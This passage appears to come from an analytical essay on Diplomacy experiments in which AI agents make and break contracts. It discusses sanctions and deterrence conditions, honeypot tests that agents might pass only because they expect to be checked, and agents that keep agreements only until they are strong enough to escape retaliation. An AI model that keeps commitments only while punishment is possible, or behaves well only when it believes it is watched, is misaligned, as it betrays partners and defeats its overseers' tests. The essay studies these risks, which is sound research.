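A more hopeful argument is that sanctions will make the same kind of agent keep its agreements. Support for the steps in this argument is similarly mixed.

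| Step | Status in the study | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Partners retaliate after a breach | Built in | The researchers wrote the rule and set α to 1 |
| Retaliation costs the offender more than it gained | Demonstrated for habitual deviators facing a majority of sanctioners | Conditional Deviators won less often than Sanctioning Agents |
| The agent takes this cost into account | Built in through tuning | The grid search compared the results of complete games |
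| Partners keep retaliating even when it hurts them | Built in, and doubtful for agents that learn | The researchers found only a near-equilibrium |
| So the agent keeps its agreements | True of over 99% of contracts, but not of those past the thresholds | The Learned Deviator still broke contracts when the gain was large and the danger small |

Sanctions reduced the Conditional Deviators' wins but did not make them more reliable. Only tuning over many thousands of games produced a deviator that kept most of its contracts. An agent entering a community of sanctioners for the first time has no such games to learn from, so it would have to predict how they will respond.

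The fourth step raises the question of who would build the sanctioners. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) doubt that changing agents' objectives will help much when private, self-interested developers build their agents independently. The sanctioning score is a change of this kind, because it gives an agent a goal other than its own victory. A company could build the score into all its own agents, but it could not make its competitors do the same.

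Hammond and colleagues also accept that a willingness to punish defectors is often essential to cooperation, but they consider vengefulness a crude way to achieve it and would prefer punishments calibrated to avoid unnecessary losses. A Sanctioning Agent does not calibrate its punishments this way, since it punishes even a trivial breach until the end of the game.

### The conditions for deterrence

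The game and the researchers together supplied five conditions that helped the sanctions work:

- Victims detected every breach of their own contracts.
- They knew who had committed it.
- They usually had units that could hurt the offender.
- Enough of the game usually remained for them to do so.
- The sanctioners never broke contracts themselves.

A simple calculation shows how much the first few conditions matter. Let g be the immediate gain from a breach and L the loss that retaliation would cause. Let d be the probability that the victim detects the breach, c the probability that it then identifies the right culprit, and r the probability that it is then able and willing to retaliate. On average, a breach pays if

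g > d × c × r × L.

Suppose that an agent gains 6 percentage points by breaking an agreement (g) and loses 10 if the other player retaliates (L). If retaliation is certain, the breach leaves the agent 4 points worse off. If each of the three probabilities that retaliation depends on is 80%, retaliation follows only about 51% of the time and loses the agent 5.1 points on average, so the breach gains 0.9 points. Fairly small weaknesses at each stage can together make a breach worthwhile. In the Diplomacy experiments, d and c were both exactly 1.

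Agents that work for different organizations may not meet these conditions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organization governs every agent. In the second, several organizations accept a common set of rules. In the third, agents deal with other agents, some of them unknown, on public infrastructure with no central authority. The Diplomacy experiments most resemble the first setting, because one team wrote all the agents and the program that checked their moves.

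Identifying a culprit is especially hard in the third setting. Hammond and colleagues point out that people can deploy software agents remotely and easily create or destroy them, so others have little reason to trust them. A punishment that lasts for the rest of the game does little to deter an agent whose owner can replace it with a new one under another name.

Automatic retaliation can also be dangerous if detection is unreliable, though Sanctioning Agents never faced this risk. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

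The fifth condition matters because widespread breaches weaken the sanctions. Once all six opponents have cheated a Sanctioning Agent, it no longer gives up anything to punish them. A community in which many sanctioners break contracts could therefore lose its deterrent even if every member still followed the sanctioning rule.

### An agent about to outgrow its rivals

Deterrence is weakest against an agent that will soon be too strong for the others to stop. The Learned Deviator's measure of danger, ψ, shows this clearly. It is the smaller of two chances of winning, the strongest partner's and everyone else's combined, which add up to 1 − Q_i, where Q_i is the deviator's own chance after the breach. It therefore can't be more than half of that sum:

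ψ ≤ (1 − Q_i)/2.

ψ is at most 0.1 when Q_i is 0.8 and at most 0.05 when Q_i is 0.9. So for any threshold on ψ above zero, a strong enough agent always treats a breach as safe, whoever its partners are.

The possible gain also shrinks, because an agent that already has a 97% chance of winning if it keeps its contracts can gain at most 3 percentage points by breaking them. The temptation is greatest somewhat earlier, when a single breach can turn a good position into an almost certain win. For example, a breach that raises the agent's chance of winning from 70% to 95% gains it 25 percentage points, while ψ is at most 0.025.

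This limit on the gain exists only because Diplomacy ends when somebody wins. Outside a game, an agent that had grown stronger than its rivals might still have agreements to keep, such as a promise to share a resource, and keeping them could remain against its interests long after anyone could enforce them. The experiments include no such case, because a winner in Diplomacy has no promises left to keep, so if anything they understate the problem.

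Rivals who foresee this may act first. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that German fear of Russia's growing power was a major cause of the First World War. Russia might have prevented the war if it had been able to commit credibly to not expanding. A rising power can therefore benefit from being able to make binding commitments about its future behavior. A long record of keeping agreements does not make its promises credible if its rivals know it kept them only because they could retaliate.

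### Keeping agreements and being disposed to keep them

Until its thresholds are met, the Learned Deviator behaves just like a Baseline Negotiator, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them play, however many games they saw. The Learned Deviator keeps its contracts because a breach looks unprofitable or unsafe by its thresholds. The Baseline Negotiator would keep them even in the position where a breach raises its chance from 70% to 95%.

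Telling them apart requires a test in which an agent would gain a lot from a breach and nobody could retaliate. Hammond and colleagues suggest such tests, which they call honeypots. In one version, an agent can defect against others when nobody seems to be monitoring it. The test is less informative for an agent that can recognize it, since it might behave well only because it expects someone to check.

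It is unclear how to give a trained agent a lasting disposition to keep agreements. In experiments that Hammond and colleagues review, learning agents cooperated more when their designers gave future rewards more weight or penalized unequal outcomes. But if developers select agents for outperforming others, they may also select for deception and aggression.

Hammond and colleagues also report a 2024 experiment in which language models played a repeated cooperation game over several generations, with successful strategies passing to later agents. Claude models cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 models started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini models often fell below 60%. The models had similar capabilities, which suggests that similarly capable models can have different dispositions. The experiment used models that are now old, and it measured cooperation, not whether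 agents kept explicit promises.

An agent that keeps its agreements can also lose by doing so, as the Baseline Negotiators did. But Sanctioning Agents always keep their contracts too, and they did well when they were in the majority. An agent can therefore always keep its agreements without being easy to exploit, provided it responds to partners who break theirs and enough of the other players are like it.

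### How far the results generalize

The researchers wrote the Conditional Deviator's rule for breaking contracts, so its breaches are not a finding. But nobody programmed it to win more often than its opponents, and that result came from playing the games. A learning process that rewarded wins would have favoured the same rule if it had found it, though the experiments can't show whether it would have.

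Another objection is that Diplomacy's design rewards betrayal, as Kramár and colleagues suggest, so we can't use the game to learn how common the temptation to break agreements is elsewhere. In that respect the game is a hard test for sanctions, and sanctions still removed most of the deviators' advantage. But Diplomacy also makes sanctioning easier, because everyone's orders are public and every player starts with armies or fleets that can strike back.

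The contracts were also unusually short, at one turn each. It is hard to know which way this affects the results, because the experiments did not vary the length. One-turn contracts should make agreements safer, since a victim can stop dealing with a cheat after a single loss. Longer contracts often require one side to act first, and the other can then take the benefit and stop, much as some language models withheld a final payment in the supplier simulation. But a longer contract can also give both sides more to lose by ending it early.

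### Welfare Diplomacy

Only one player can win a standard game outright, which might be the main reason players benefit from breaking agreements. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) introduced a variant that removes this limit. Each winter, a player receives Welfare Points equal to its supply centres minus its units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

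A player with five centres and five units earns nothing that year, while one with five centres and two units earns three points. If the players control all 34 centres, together they earn nothing when they have a unit for each centre and 34 points a year when they have no units. Everyone can therefore gain by disarming together, whereas in the standard game one player can gain only if others lose. But a player who disarms leaves their centres open to attack.

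Mukobi and colleagues proved that mutual disarmament can be a Nash equilibrium in a simplified version of Diplomacy with at least six players. Each player starts with one unit in its home centre and takes a neighbouring neutral centre on the first turn. In the winter of an agreed year, everyone disbands all their units. If any player deviates, the others seize that player's centres. All players collect more points the earlier they disarm.

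The plan works unless a player rearms with exactly two years left to play. That player may have time to take the others' undefended centres, while the others no longer have time to retaliate. So even when everyone can do well, a player can gain by breaking the agreement too late to be punished. The proof also doesn't require the threats to be credible, as Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge in noting that a Nash equilibrium need not be subgame perfect.

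They then had language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play both versions of the game and talk to one another in ordinary language. Newer models have long since replaced these two. The researchers ran five games for each set-up, most of them lasting ten game years. Players took fewer supply centres from one another under the welfare rules than under the standard ones. Most of the agents achieved high welfare by disarming together, but were also highly exploitable when the researchers introduced policies designed to take advantage of them.

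These results suggest that the scoring rule strongly affects how much agents fight, but isn't the only reason agents gain from betrayal. Peaceful agents were easy to exploit under the welfare rules, much as Baseline Negotiators were in the standard game. The comparison is indirect, because taking a supply centre doesn't necessarily break a promise and these agents had no formal contracts. A more direct test would be to train a value function on Welfare Points and repeat the contract experiments with it.

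### How other researchers have used the study

*Should I Trust You?* lists the contract experiments with research on Werewolf and poker as studies of deception in games. Mukobi and colleagues include them in a list of research on language models in Diplomacy, which is not quite accurate because the agents used no language model. Hammond and colleagues discuss many of the same problems of trust and commitment but do not cite the study, so their survey is not evidence that AI risk researchers rely on it.

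Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023) studied messages between human players in *It Takes Two to Negotiate*. They credit DeepMind's experiments with the insight that penalizing players who defect could improve cooperation. They also argue that, to keep the problem computable, both these experiments and the work on Cicero left out much of real negotiation, including sharing information, building rapport, stalling for time and dealing with more than one partner at once.

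The agents' contracts don't express friendliness or reasoning, both of which are common in human players' messages. In samples of sentences that human players had marked as truthful, about 65% showed friendliness and 79% contained some kind of reasoning, such as a justification or a guess about another player's plans. A person who receives a friendly explanation along with a promise may be easier to deceive than an agent that receives only a list of moves, or may be better able to judge whether the promise is sincere.

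Kramár and colleagues write that their experiments offer insight into the risks of complex agents that can misrepresent their intentions, and that the ability to break agreements is a barrier to cooperation between AI agents. Mukobi and colleagues worry that Diplomacy itself encourages the development of skills in deception, betrayal and collusion.

Others have good reason to see a toy result, since the agents know the exact rules of their world, exchange only simple contracts and stop learning before the experiments begin. They also differ from the agents that companies now deploy. Reid and colleagues base their framework on language-model agents and say only that it may extend to narrow reinforcement-learning agents. Applying the Diplomacy results to language models requires the reverse assumption, that findings about narrow reinforcement-learning agents extend to language-model agents.

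Both readings are reasonable because they concern different parts of the results. The winrates come from one game and one set of networks, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers elsewhere. The reasoning behind them is more general. An agent that keeps promises only when doing so helps it succeed is least reliable when others can no longer punish it for breaking them.

The results are much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will seek power. The researchers gave every agent the goal of winning, and players win Diplomacy by taking territory. The agents' efforts to expand therefore reflect the game's objective, so they can't show whether a system trained for some other purpose would try to gain power over its rivals.
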